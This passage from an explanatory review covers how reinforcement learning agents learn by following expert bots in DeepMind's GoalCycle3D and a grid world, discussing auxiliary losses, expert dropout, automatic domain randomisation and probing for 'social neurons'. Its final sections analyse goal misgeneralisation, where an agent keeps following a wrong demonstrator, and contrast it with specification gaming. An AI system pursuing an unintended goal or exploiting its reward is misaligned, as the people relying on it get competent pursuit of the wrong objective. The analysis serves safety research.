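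Reward corrects this slowly, if at all. The agent earns more once it follows the expert, but it can't follow until its network responds to the expert's position. Until then, the expert's movements are just another source of variation between episodes. Researchers have therefore added an auxiliary loss, which is a prediction task that the network trains on alongside the reward objective. The quantity to minimise becomes

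L = L_RL + c · L_aux

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the prediction error, and c determines how much the prediction error counts. Because the prediction and the policy share most of the network, anything the shared layers learn to represent for the prediction is also available to the policy.

### Predicting the next view

Ndousse and colleagues trained their agents to predict their own next observation:

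ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

L_aux = (1/T) Σ_t |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

Here s_t is the agent's view at step t, a_t is its action, ŝ_{t+1} is the predicted next view, T is the number of steps and the weight c is 3. The network passes each 27 × 27 pixel view through several layers and an LSTM with 192 units. The policy uses the LSTM's output to choose an action, and a separate branch combines the same output with the chosen action to predict the next view.

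This loss lets the agent learn from episodes without reward. In the earlier example, a novice sees an expert open a door with a key but earns nothing, so the policy gradient for that episode is zero. But if the network predicted that the door would stay closed, the prediction error still changes the shared layers so that they better represent what happened. Value-based methods get a similar signal only temporarily. Their estimates start as small random numbers, and fitting each state's estimate to the next state's links the features of the two states until the estimates reach zero.

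A lack of rewards can explain only part of the problem in GoalCycle, because the first goal always earns a point. Agents trained without the auxiliary loss collected that point but didn't learn that the expert's path shows which goal comes next.

To predict the next view well, the network also has to predict the expert's next move. It isn't given the expert's actions or labels that mark which parts of the picture are agents. The loss doesn't make the learner copy the moves it predicts, so the learner can still stop following an expert if following earns little reward.

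Because the formula uses absolute error, a pixel's expected error is lowest when the network predicts its median value. If the expert is equally likely to appear in any of three tiles, the best prediction shows it in none of them. The network lowers its error by showing the expert only where it is more likely than not to appear, so training favours learning whatever makes the expert's moves predictable.

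The network must also predict the expert's colour, which changes after a reward or a penalty. When the expert is about to step onto a goal, its next colour depends on whether that goal is correct. Predicting the colour may therefore give the network a small incentive to remember the order of the goals even while the expert is visible, although Ndousse and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Prediction, reconstruction and no auxiliary loss

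Ndousse and colleagues compared this prediction loss with a simpler one, in which the network reproduces the current view:

ŝ_t = f(s_t, a_t)

L_aux = (1/T) Σ_t |s_t − ŝ_t|

Each picture contains 2,187 numbers and the LSTM has only 192 units, so the network has to learn a compact description of the picture that includes where the expert is. It does not need to learn how the expert moves.

The team trained five runs of each kind of agent in the three-goal game, with different random seeds.

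| Auxiliary loss | Experts present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No | Every run stopped after one goal, for at most 1 point |
| None | Yes | Every run earned at most 1 point |
| Reconstruction | Yes | Better than no auxiliary loss, but worse than prediction |
| Prediction | Yes | Highest performance; most runs surpassed the experts |

Neither the experts nor the prediction loss was enough alone. The loss taught a solitary agent how the grid world works but did not help it get past the first goal, and an agent trained only on reward did not benefit from the presence of experts. In the team's tests in unfamiliar environments, agents that had learned from experts did better than solitary agents that had also trained with the prediction loss, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

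Most of the successful runs also outscored imitation learners, which had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. The agents in these runs could beat the experts because they let the experts make the mistakes that lowered the score, and followed them only once the experts had found the correct order.

Ndousse and colleagues are inconsistent about how many runs surpassed the experts. In the text, they report that most runs with the prediction loss did, but in a caption they report four out of five for the reconstruction loss. Elsewhere in the paper, they also label agents trained on prediction as reconstruction agents. The caption probably contains the same mistake, in which case four of the five prediction runs surpassed the experts.

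The advantage of prediction over no auxiliary loss is fairly convincing. If the two were equally likely to produce a run that beats the experts, a split of four to none would occur only about one time in 40. The advantage over reconstruction is less certain. Runs either reached the experts' level or learned nothing, so one or two lucky runs could change an average considerably. Ndousse and colleagues left out confidence intervals for this reason. With five runs each, a split of four to two in favour of prediction, for example, could easily occur by chance.

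Reconstruction helped even though it does not involve predicting the expert's behaviour. Part of the benefit of these auxiliary losses may therefore come just from representing the expert's position, which an agent needs in order to follow the expert.

The prediction error is not a good measure of the agent's progress, because it can rise while the agent improves. This happens when the agent discovers a new behaviour and sees situations that the network has not yet learned to predict. The network also predicted the result of standing still less accurately than the result of moving, because the agent rarely chose to stand still.

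### Learning from imperfect experts

The prediction loss helps an agent use whatever experts are present, so how much it helps may depend on how good they are. Ndousse and colleagues repeated the training with experts that had not fully mastered the game. The learners still did better than agents trained alone, but they earned less reward than learners with near-optimal experts, and only one run in five surpassed the imperfect experts.

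Weaker experts are not necessarily easier to beat. A learner that waits for the expert to find the order depends on the expert to find it, and one that follows too early can lose 1.5 points at a wrong goal. When the expert makes more mistakes, its path is also a less reliable sign of where the reward is, which may make following harder to learn.

The two groups of experts may have differed in more than skill. The imperfect experts' weights stayed fixed, while the near-optimal experts apparently continued to train at a low learning rate. The experiment still shows that agents can benefit from imperfect experts, but it is weaker evidence of how much the learner's performance drops when the expert is less skilled.

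### Predicting where the expert is

Predicting the whole view divides the network's capacity among everything in it, including walls and goals. Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind instead used a loss that concerns only the expert's position. They call it an attention loss, in the biological sense of picking out what is important, and it is not directly related to the attention mechanism in transformers.

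*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the calculation at each step:

1. The LSTM produces the belief b_t.
2. The network appends the five numbers of the agent's current action.
3. Two small layers, with 32 and 64 units, process the result. Each unit outputs zero if its value would otherwise be negative.
4. The network predicts three coordinates for the expert's position, measured from the agent's own position and direction.
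5. Training compares these with the true coordinates and adds up the absolute errors.

The attention loss has a weight of 10 relative to the MPO loss. With e_t equal to 1 if the expert is visible and 0 if it is hidden, its contribution is

10 · e_t · (|x̂_t − x_t| + |ŷ_t − y_t| + |ẑ_t − z_t|)

where x_t, y_t and z_t are the true coordinates, scaled to a fixed range, and the hats mark predictions. When dropout hides the expert, the loss is zero. The network doesn't have to guess where a hidden expert has gone.

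Because the prediction layers are small, they can do little to reconstruct the expert's position from faint traces in the belief, so the belief has to represent the position in a form that is easy to use. The prediction error therefore changes the weights of the LSTM and the layers before it. The policy receives the same belief and can then learn from reward to move towards the expert.

Like the loss used by Ndousse and colleagues, the attention loss changes what the agent represents, while the reward determines how the agent uses that representation. The loss does not itself reward the agent for staying close to the expert. An agent that tracked the expert accurately but always walked away from it could also have a low prediction error.

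The true coordinates come from the agent's separate position sensor, which is needed only during training, to calculate the error and adjust the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the designers can remove both the sensor and the prediction layers without changing the agent's actions. By then, the network has learned to estimate the expert's position from the LIDAR.

Because the coordinates are only a training target and not an input to the policy, the agent can't learn to depend on them and doesn't need the sensor after training. The designers still need to know the expert's position throughout training, which is easy in a simulator but might require cameras or a tracking device on the cook in a real kitchen. They also have to decide in advance that the other player is worth tracking. The loss used by Ndousse and colleagues avoids both requirements because its target is the agent's own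 next observation.

### Past, present and future positions

The expert's current position is only one possible target. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives a more general form:

(x̂_{t+n}, ŷ_{t+n}, ẑ_{t+n}) = MLP([b_t; a_t])

MLP stands for the small prediction layers, and n is the number of steps from the present to the predicted position. If n is positive, the network must predict where the expert will be, which might help it model the expert's behaviour. If n is negative, it must recall where the expert was, which might improve its memory. The DeepMind team tried several values and found that n = 0, the present, worked best.

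Ndousse and colleagues had found the opposite, that predicting the next view worked better than reproducing the current one. The two results are compatible because the expert moves much further per step in the grid world, where one step forward crosses a whole tile. In GoalCycle3D, the bot takes dozens of steps to travel between spheres, so its next position is almost the same as its current one, which is why the DeepMind team left out n = 1 and n = −1. The Ndousse loss also covers the whole picture, while the DeepMind loss covers only three coordinates.

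Even the expert's present position can be hard to predict, because the expert may be behind an obstacle or in a gap between the LIDAR's rays. The network then has to combine the last sighting of the expert with an estimate of how it has moved since, which the preprint compares to working memory. The agent's current action should help little, because it has not yet affected the position being predicted. It would be more useful for predicting future positions, which depend partly on where the agent goes.

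The team also tested different weights for the loss. Agents trained with a higher weight paid more attention to the expert and became better at learning from it, so the team used a weight of 10 in all its experiments. This weight isn't comparable with the weight of 3 that Ndousse and colleagues used, because the losses measure different errors and the reinforcement learning algorithms differ.

A third test added random noise to the true coordinates during training. Such noise sometimes prevents overfitting, but here it made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for anyone measuring the expert's position with imperfect equipment, although a real tracker might have systematic errors that random noise does not reproduce.

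The team reports these comparisons mainly as graphs, so it is hard to judge how much worse the other choices were. The next test, which removed the loss altogether, gave a much clearer result.

### Removing the attention loss

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent, MED––, with all of MEDAL's components except the attention loss, in the same small five-goal worlds. Over ten runs, its average score and average CT score were both zero. They describe it as treating other agents as "noisy background information" and attempting the task as if it were alone.

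MED–– probably learned to avoid all the spheres, as the solitary agents did. An agent that does not connect the rewards with the expert loses points on average when it touches spheres. Once it avoids them, it never collects the rewards beside the expert from which it could have learned to follow the expert.

Dropout may have made this worse. MED–– could see the expert for only about half of its training, and whatever it learned about spheres while the expert was hidden would discourage it from touching them. The team did not train an agent with a permanent expert and no attention loss, which would have shown how much dropout contributed. But Ndousse and colleagues did so in the grid world, and those agents also failed, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

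The result also qualifies Bhoopchand and colleagues' claim in the same paper that agents may learn cultural transmission purely from individual reward, as long as the environment contains knowledgeable players and the agents have a few suitable biases. MEDAL receives no reward for imitating the expert or staying near it. But in these experiments, one of the biases was a training signal that gave the expert's exact position at every step when the expert was visible, and without that signal the agent learned nothing useful from reward.

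### The social neuron

The DeepMind team next looked for signs of the attention loss inside the trained networks. It used linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activations, to test whether the belief encoded whether the expert was present. If such a classifier can extract a piece of information, the network must represent it in a fairly direct form.

Bhoopchand and colleagues ran each trained agent for 200 episodes without further training, varying the goals and the moment the expert disappeared. At every step they recorded the belief and whether the expert was present. They used 70 per cent of these records to train the classifier and the rest to test it.

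The classifier assigns a weight to each of the 512 numbers in the belief, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted numbers to decide whether the expert is "present" or "absent". Equal weights would be about 0.002 each. The team called a number a social neuron if its weight exceeded 0.05, about 25 times as much. In both MEDAL and MEDAL-ADR, the few social neurons held more than 90 per cent of the total weight, and their activations changed sharply in size or sign when the expert disappeared. MED–– had no social neurons.

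The team then intervened on the test records in two ways:

- It replaced the social neurons' activations with random values and left the other neurons unchanged.
- It replaced every other neuron's activation with random values and left the social neurons unchanged.

If the classifier depends on the social neurons, its accuracy should fall sharply in the first case and change little in the second. For comparison, the team measured accuracy with all 512 activations replaced. The random values came from a normal distribution that resembled each neuron's usual activity, so they were plausible in size.

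Bhoopchand and colleagues chart the classifier's accuracies but do not list the percentages. They report a stark difference between the agents in how accurately the classifier detected the expert, and conclude that the attention loss is at least partly responsible for representations that include other players. The results varied little over ten seeds. The same neurons stood out each time, so the seeds were probably ten trainings of the classifier on the same agents rather than ten separately trained agents of each kind.

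The cautious wording "at least partly" is appropriate because the attention loss is zero when the expert is hidden, so it does not directly train the network to tell presence from absence. MEDAL has another reason to represent the difference, since it should follow a visible expert and rely on its memory when the expert is gone. MED–– never learned to do either, so it did not need a social neuron. Its lack of one could therefore be a cause or a result of its failure to learn the task. Probing copies of MEDAL saved before it learned to follow could separate these explanations. If those copies already had social neurons, the attention loss would be the likely source.

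The interventions also show only which neurons the classifier relies on, not whether the agent uses them to act, because the team changed activations in recorded data and measured the effect on the classifier. A more direct test would change a social neuron while the agent was running. If the agent then ignored a visible expert, or began to repeat the route from memory with the expert still beside it, this would show that the neuron affects its behaviour.

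### Noticing and keeping

An agent that notices the expert can still forget everything the expert did. ME–AL had the attention loss and an expert that was always present, and it learned to follow but not to recall. Similarly, one agent with the prediction loss lost its ability to solve the three-goal game alone. The DeepMind experiments thus cover three of the four combinations of attention loss and dropout:

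| | Expert always present | Expert dropout |
|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | Not tested | Scores zero |
| Attention loss | Follows but does not recall | Follows and recalls |

The attention loss encourages the belief to contain the expert's current position, which is enough for following. To continue alone, the agent needs the order of the spheres, because the expert's last position is soon out of date. An agent could predict the expert's position perfectly at every step without storing any of the spheres it had visited.

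An auxiliary loss could train memory more directly. Predicting the expert's past position partly did this, but it trained the agent to remember a location rather than the order of the spheres. A better target might be the last four spheres the expert entered, because the three trips between them are enough to determine the order in a five-goal game. The DeepMind team does not report trying this. The designers would have to specify what the agent should remember, whereas dropout lets the agent learn this from reward.

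### When the loss may be unnecessary

Bhoopchand and colleagues think the need for an attention loss depends on how much the expert stands out from the rest of the environment. They write that the loss "might become superfluous" in a simple enough setting or with a powerful enough learning algorithm. They also note that human infants are biased towards watching other living things from a very young age, which suggests that some built-in attention to others may be a useful shortcut even for capable learners.

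Borsa and colleagues' results support the first part of this view. Their agents learned to find and follow an expert through a maze from the reward for reaching the goal alone. The mazes were simple and a wrong turn only wasted time, so an agent could keep exploring until it reached a goal near the expert by chance. Ndousse and colleagues also used a grid world, but theirs penalized wrong goals, and agents without an auxiliary loss failed there. This suggests that the penalty for exploring matters as well as how easy the expert is to see. However, the two studies also used different algorithms and experts, and only Borsa's experts had information that the learners lacked.

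No experiment has yet varied these factors separately. Researchers could do so in GoalCycle3D by training agents without the attention loss, either with more LIDAR rays to make the expert easier to detect or with a lower penalty so that early mistakes reduce the reward less. If more rays made the loss unnecessary, that would suggest it mainly compensates for poor sensors. If a lower penalty did, the loss would mainly help the agent learn that the expert is useful before it learns to avoid the spheres.

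## Adjusting task difficulty so that the expert stays useful

With memory, expert dropout and an attention loss, an agent can learn to follow an expert and remember what the expert did. But if the training tasks stay easy, the agent eventually learns to solve them without the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw this happen and used automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to prevent it. ADR widens or narrows the range of training tasks according to how well the agent is doing.

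### Four phases when tasks stay easy

The team trained an agent on four-goal games in a small, flat, empty world and never changed the difficulty. The published paper gives the world's width as 20 metres, while the preprint gives 16. Training had four phases.

| Phase | CT score | Raw score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Low | Hardly improves | Learns to move around |
| Following | Rises to 0.75 | Rises | Stays with the bot |
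| Remembering | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising | Repeats the order while the bot is hidden |
| Independence | Falls towards 0 | Still rising | Finds the order by experiment |

In the last phase, the agent tries spheres, uses the rewards to work out the order and then repeats it. With four goals, a player with a good memory finds the order with at most one mistake. Its first guess fails in a third of episodes and its second in another third. Each mistake loses a point where a correct move would have earned one, so experimenting lowers the score by about 1.3 points per episode on average. That is very little compared with the 33 or so points per episode that the bot earns in a 20-metre world, by the earlier estimate of its speed.

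The agent can more than make up for this loss by touching the edge of each sphere instead of walking to the centre as the bot does. Spheres in a 20-metre world are 4.5 metres across, so the agent can save several metres on a trip.

An agent that can remember a sequence probably learns to experiment more easily. If dropout hides the expert before the agent has seen the whole sequence, the agent has to guess the rest. Earlier in training, a correct guess would have earned it one point, but now it can remember the guess and earn points on every later lap.

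Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that agents learn to experiment only after learning from an expert. Their evidence is the solitary agent that avoided all the spheres, but that agent trained on five-goal games, where guessing loses more reward. A solitary agent trained in the same four-goal world would have been a fairer comparison.

### Is independence a failure?

Independence has the highest raw score of the four phases. In this phase the agent outscores the bot and can work alone, which many designers would want. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as a bridge to this ability.

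The drawback is that experimenting may not work as well on harder tasks. Four goals allow only three circuits, but six allow 60, so an agent would have to make more mistakes to find the right one. Following an expert for a single lap would show it the right circuit, but an agent that had stopped watching experts would lose this advantage.

The agent may still be watching the expert even though its CT score has fallen. An ideal agent that learns the order from an expert if one is present, and experiments if not, would have a CT score of only about 0.04, because the expert saves it about 1.3 points out of 33. An agent that ignored experts would score 0. The two-action test could distinguish these two agents, because only the one that watched would consistently go round in the expert's direction.

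*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* says that the DeepMind team avoided the fourth phase for "expediency". The team wanted to study robust cultural transmission and left independence for future work. The paper argues that to keep the agent in the third phase, the tasks must be hard enough that learning from the expert always yields more reward than working alone.

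The team compares this to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. The CT score measures a similar gap by subtracting the agent's solo score from its scores with an expert.

This gap would be small for an ideal agent throughout GoalCycle3D, because it could find the correct order with a few experiments, even in a large world with obstacles. ADR therefore probably works by giving the agent new difficulties before it learns to experiment, rather than by making the expert indispensable.

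### How ADR chooses the tasks

OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR) in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), where it was used to train a policy in simulation that then ran on a real robot hand. In earlier work, engineers manually chose ranges for properties such as friction and kept them fixed during training. ADR instead starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. OpenAI hypothesized that a network with memory would learn to adapt to each environment if there were too many to store a separate solution for each.

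The DeepMind team varied its tasks for a similar reason, since an agent that always trained on the same task could memorise a route and ignore the expert. The team's version of ADR uses seven parameters to describe a GoalCycle3D task. Five set the width of the world, the densities of two kinds of obstacle, and the height and frequency of bumps in the ground. The other two set the bot's speed and the probability that it switches between visible and hidden.

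Each parameter λ_i has a lower boundary φ_i^L and an upper boundary φ_i^H, and every value between them is equally likely. The probability density of a complete task is therefore

P(λ) = Π_i 1/(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

The supplement by Bhoopchand and colleagues describes how the boundaries move:

1. Every ten minutes, the system draws new parameters for each of 192 simulations running in parallel. With a fixed probability, it sets one randomly chosen parameter to a boundary value and draws the other six from their ranges. This is called boundary sampling. Otherwise it draws all seven from their ranges.
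2. Each simulation runs the three test episodes needed to calculate the CT score.
3. If a simulation has a parameter set to a boundary, the system adds its CT score to a list for that boundary.
4. The system averages each list. If the average is above 0.85, it moves the boundary outwards by one step. If the average is below 0.75, it moves the boundary inwards by one step.

Between draws, the agent trains for 30 to 50 episodes in each simulation with the same parameters.

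Boundary sampling tests the agent at the edge of its current training range. Averaging results over all tasks instead could let good results in small worlds hide poor results in large ones.

Suppose that training worlds currently measure between 20 and 23 metres, and that three simulations have their width set to 23. In one of them, the bot earns 30 points. The agent earns 30 with the bot always present, 24 if it leaves halfway and 0 alone. The CT score is

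½ · 30/30 + ½ · 24/30 = 0.90

If the other two simulations score 0.88 and 0.83, the average is 0.87, which exceeds 0.85, so the upper boundary moves from 23 to 24 metres. The next simulations drawn at this boundary have 24-metre worlds. An average of 0.80 would then leave the boundary at 24 metres, and 0.72 would move it back to 23.

The lower bound stays at 20 metres, so the agent still trains in small worlds. The change raises the average width by only half a metre.

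The table shows how far six of the ranges had widened when the team saved the copy of MEDAL-ADR that it analysed. The last column gives the range reached as a share of the widest range allowed.

| Parameter | Starting value | Widest range allowed | Step | Range reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World width (metres) | 20 | 20–32 | 1 | 20–26 | 50% |
| Flat obstacles per square metre | 0.0001 | 0.0001–0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001–0.0024 | 23% |
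| Upright obstacles per square metre | 0 | 0–0.2 | 0.0005 | 0–0.0255 | 13% |
| Frequency of bumps | 0.01 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01–0.1 | 100% |
| Bot speed | 11 | 7–14 | 0.1 | 9.0–13.7 | 67% |
| Switching probability | 20/1800 | 2/1800–40/1800 | 2/1800 | 2/1800–40/1800 | 100% |

The table omits bump height because the supplement gives it on two scales that do not match. At the highest obstacle densities reached, a 26-metre world would contain about 17 upright obstacles and one or two flat ones.

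### What the thresholds require

Suppose an agent earns nothing in episodes with no expert. If it follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing, its CT score is exactly 0.75, the lower threshold, so its tasks become neither harder nor easier. To exceed the upper threshold of 0.85, it must also earn more than 40 per cent of the expert's rate after the expert leaves. ADR therefore widens a range only once the agent shows some recall.

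However, a low CT score can mean either that a task is too hard or that the agent no longer needs the expert. ADR treats both as signs that the task is too hard. If an agent became independent, its CT score would fall below 0.75 and ADR would give it easier tasks, which would make the expert even less useful. To avoid this, ADR must make tasks harder while the agent is still in the remembering phase.

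### Why the raw score is a poor guide

OpenAI set its thresholds on the number of successes in an episode. Such thresholds would work poorly in GoalCycle3D because the highest possible score depends on the task. In five-goal games, the bot earns about 23 points in a 32-metre world and perhaps 37 in a 20-metre one, so a threshold of 30 might be easy to reach in the smaller world but impossible in the larger. ADR would then stop widening the range even if the agent played as well as possible. The CT score avoids this problem because it divides by the expert's score.

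Dividing the agent's raw score by the expert's would also solve the problem of scale. This ratio would stay high if the agent became independent, so ADR would continue to make the tasks harder. The ratio might suit designers who want an agent that can work alone. The CT score suits the DeepMind team's aim better because it also measures how much the agent gains from the expert. The team did not report an experiment comparing the two measures.

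### Dropout as part of the difficulty

ADR also adjusts how often the expert disappears, because the switching probability is one of its parameters. The average gap starts at 90 steps and grows to as many as 900 in some tasks, so the agent practises short-term recall before longer recall.

ADR adjusts the switching probability less precisely than the other parameters. The three test episodes use fixed patterns of expert presence and absence, so their CT score does not depend on this probability. A high score at the 2/1800 boundary shows that the agent is doing well in general, but not that it can handle that switching rate. This may help explain why the switching probability reached its full range while the obstacle densities covered less than a quarter of theirs. Testing the agent with the switching probability it is training on would give ADR more relevant information.

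The bot's speed affects the test episodes. A slower bot completes fewer laps before it leaves, and a faster one is harder to keep up with.

### Larger worlds without independence

Bhoopchand and colleagues first tested ADR on a single parameter. All worlds started at 16 metres, and the upper boundary rose by 1 metre whenever the CT score exceeded 0.8. They report that the boundary eventually reached the maximum of 37 metres.

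The agent again learned to follow and then to remember, but it did not enter the independence phase. Its CT score rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training. Its raw score fell as the worlds grew, but even a perfect player's score would have fallen.

The agent's CT score on the probe tasks, where the expert is a recording of a human, rose as the training worlds grew. It stayed below its training score even after the training worlds had become larger than the probe worlds. The preprint suggests that the change of expert was one reason.

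These results show that ADR can delay independence for a whole training run, but not that it can prevent independence indefinitely. The worlds stop growing at 37 metres, and an agent that kept training after that might still learn to experiment.

### The run with all seven parameters

The team trained MEDAL-ADR with all seven parameters for more than 300 hours. At about 4 million steps per hour, that is about 1.2 billion steps, or about 670,000 episodes. The learning algorithm used each piece of experience 55 times on average.

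For about the first 100 hours, the agent learned to use the expert in a small set of simple tasks. The ranges then began to widen, and the CT score on the probe tasks dropped sharply. ADR stopped widening the ranges until the agent recovered at about 150 hours. From then on, different ranges widened at different times as the agent learned skills such as jumping over obstacles.

After 200 hours, the upper boundary for world width fell sharply and remained unstable for a long time. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes this to a lack of coordination between the boundaries. When the system tests the largest worlds, it draws the other parameters from their current ranges. If the range for obstacles has just widened, the agent may do worse because of the obstacles, and the system will then lower the upper boundary for width.

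By the end, the agent's CT score on the empty four-goal probes was 0.85. It scored lower on the five-goal probes, even though it had trained only on five-goal games. Four-goal orders are shorter and there are fewer possible ones, which may have made them easier to remember despite being new. According to the supplement, the five-goal results were lower because the worlds were larger.

The supplement also describes all the probes as outside the training range because no training world reached 32 metres. That reason applies to the complex probes, but the published paper lists the empty ones as 20 metres wide.

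The team chose which saved copy of the agent to analyse by the width of its ranges and its training CT score, not by its performance on the probes, so the probes remain a fair test.

### Random difficulty and maximum difficulty

To test whether the gradual increase mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues trained two other versions of the agent. One drew its tasks uniformly from the full range of difficulty settings throughout training, and the other trained at the hardest settings from the start. They trained each version with ten random seeds and tested it on complex five-goal probes.

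MEDAL-ADR had clearly higher scores and CT scores than two other agents. According to the preprint, the one given uniformly random tasks reached only half of MEDAL-ADR's CT score and was competitive only on some tasks. The one that began at maximum difficulty hardly learned at all.

The second failure makes sense because a beginner in a large world with obstacles is much less likely to collect its first rewards near the expert by luck. If an easy task is one where all five world parameters fall in the lowest third of their ranges, only one in 243 uniformly sampled tasks is easy, while all the early tasks under ADR are easy.

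The probes give a fairer comparison than the training curves, because each version trained on tasks of different difficulty. The agent with random tasks had access to the same range of settings, so the probe results show that the order of the tasks matters. The system may not need to measure the agent's progress, since an agent whose tasks became harder on a fixed timetable might have done as well, and the team did not test one. But measuring progress lets the system delay harder tasks while the agent is struggling, as it did between 100 and 150 hours.

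ADR is used to preserve agents' ability to learn by cultural transmission as the tasks become harder. The team concludes that ADR is not necessary for this ability to emerge, since agents in small, simple worlds acquire it without ADR.

### Unfamiliar worlds, games and experts

The team then tested the selected agent on new tasks, some with parameters up to about 20 per cent beyond its training range. They measured its performance with the normalised score, which is 1 for perfect following without recall and 2 for perfect following and perfect recall.

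For the published paper, Bhoopchand and colleagues varied one world parameter at a time and kept the others at the easiest values from training. The agent could follow the expert and remember in most of these worlds, including many beyond its training range, though its score fell gradually as worlds got larger and the ground got bumpier. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that performance stayed stable as obstacles became denser, until the density was well outside the training range.

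Testing one difficulty at a time can miss problems that arise when several occur together. The preprint also describes tests that varied terrain and obstacles together, on scales where 1 is the hardest setting tested and the training range ends at about 0.8. The agent's score fell below 1, the ambiguous result discussed earlier, only when both settings exceeded 0.8.

The agent's recall was consistent for expert speeds from 7.2 to 16.4, a range that extends beyond both ends of the training range. It was also consistent when the expert disappeared slightly more often than in training or stayed visible until its final departure.

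Changing the number of goals or adding noise to the expert's movement had a larger effect. Agents still followed the expert but failed at recall in the two cases already described, six-goal paths with many crossings and noise between 30 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent noise, the expert was no longer useful even for following.

Six-goal paths with many crossings are difficult because they contain more spheres than the agent had trained with, and because paths with more crossings tend to be longer. The agent therefore has to remember a longer sequence for more time. Researchers could separate the two effects by placing the spheres so that paths with and without crossings have the same length.

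ADR never varied the number of goals or the noise in the expert's movement. The preprint suggests that the agent would need more varied training to remember longer sequences. A simple way to test this would be to add the number of goals as an eighth parameter, so that ADR could introduce six-goal games once the agent reliably remembered five.

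## Wrong demonstrations and environments where nothing is transmitted

An agent that remembers demonstrations well also remembers bad ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind tested MEDAL-ADR with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order for half an episode and then disappeared. The agent followed the bot and kept repeating the wrong path after the bot disappeared. It had evidence of its mistakes, because it lost a point for each wrong sphere and the previous step's reward is one of its inputs.

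*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes another version, in which the bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one while staying visible. The agent had spent half the episode collecting points in the correct order, but it kept following the bot. In training, a visible expert had never contradicted what the agent remembered, so the agent had never learned from reward whether to trust the expert or its memory.

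The DeepMind team illustrates each case with the agent's path in a single episode, which doesn't show how often each one occurs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, reports scores. Paired with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in an incorrect order, the MEDAL-ADR agent scored far below a policy that acts at random.

### How wrong a demonstration can be

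Some wrong orders score much lower than others. Five spheres form 12 circuits if we ignore direction, and only one of them is correct. A trip between two spheres earns a point if they are neighbours in the correct circuit and loses a point otherwise, so the score for following a circuit depends on how many correct pairs it contains.

| Correct pairs in the demonstrated circuit | Number of circuits | Points per lap |
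|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |

Five of the 11 wrong circuits give a small positive score, and the average across all 11 is a loss of less than half a point per lap. With four spheres, both wrong circuits score zero per lap. An anti-expert that picked a wrong circuit at random would therefore do little harm to the agent's score. Since the agent scored far below random, its anti-expert was probably making mostly wrong trips.

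A wrong lap also contains enough information to correct it. Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, purple, and the bot shows red, blue, green, purple, yellow. An agent that follows it earns points from red to blue, from blue to green and from purple to yellow. It loses points from green to purple and from yellow back to red. The rewarded trips form two chains, red–blue–green and purple–yellow, which can join into a circuit in only two ways. The penalties rule out the one the bot showed, so the agent should swap purple and yellow.

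The same is true of every wrong circuit in a five-goal game. The rewards and penalties from one complete lap are consistent with only one correct order. An ideal player would therefore need to follow a bad expert for at most one lap, but MEDAL-ADR repeated the wrong path.

### Why the agent keeps trusting the expert

ADR made the expert faster or slower and hid it for longer, but it never changed the order the expert followed. MEDAL-ADR could also cope with some noise in the expert's movement, but an expert that wobbles on its way to the right sphere still shows the right order. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the agent's failure unsurprising because it had trained only with near-perfect experts.

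Bayes' rule makes the reason more precise. After some penalties, the odds that the expert is wrong are

P(wrong | penalties) / P(right | penalties) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [P(penalties | wrong) / P(penalties | right)]

In training, P(wrong) was practically zero, so the first factor on the right was too, and no realistic number of penalties could raise the odds much. The agent sometimes lost points, but nearly always through its own mistakes, such as touching the wrong sphere, and the best response was to return to the expert's path. Even an agent that made ideal use of its training experience would therefore trust a bad expert.

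Suppose instead that one training expert in ten had shown the worst possible order, and that the agent made a mistake on 2 per cent of trips. The probability that the expert was wrong would rise from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent after the agent's first penalty, and to more than 99 per cent after a second in a row. So even a fairly small share of bad experts could make it worthwhile for the agent to pay attention to penalties.

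### Capable behaviour with the wrong goal

Bhoopchand and colleagues call this failure objective misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines it as a failure of robustness in which a trained program competently pursues an undesired goal that leads to good results in training but bad results in new situations.

Everything MEDAL-ADR did in training fits either of two goals: to visit the spheres in the order that earns reward, or to visit them in the order the expert shows. With a correct expert, both goals lead to the same path and score, so training cannot favour either. With an anti-expert, the paths differ, and the agent follows the expert's. It fails even though it can still find its way between spheres and remember a sequence.

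The failure also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote, because the reward in GoalCycle3D correctly penalises the wrong order. DeepMind (2022) notes that its team came across this example in earlier work rather than designing it. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* also describes it as found "in the wild".

That discussion also explains why the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If human labellers train a language model, how a failure is classified may depend on how they would have reacted to an answer the model never gave. GoalCycle3D avoids this problem because its scoring rule gives a definite reward for any path, including ones that never occurred in training.

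However, a lack of skill may also have contributed. The intended behaviour is to abandon the bad demonstration and find the order by experiment. MEDAL-ADR had not learned to do this, since it also fails when no expert appears. If it had stopped following the anti-expert, it would probably have scored near zero, which is better than a large negative score but still a failure.

The agent that outgrew the bot in small four-goal worlds would be a better test, because it could both follow and experiment. If it also kept to a wrong order, lack of skill could not explain it. The test should use five goals or a demonstrator that doesn't complete whole circuits, since a wrong four-goal circuit loses nothing on average.

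### Training with unreliable experts

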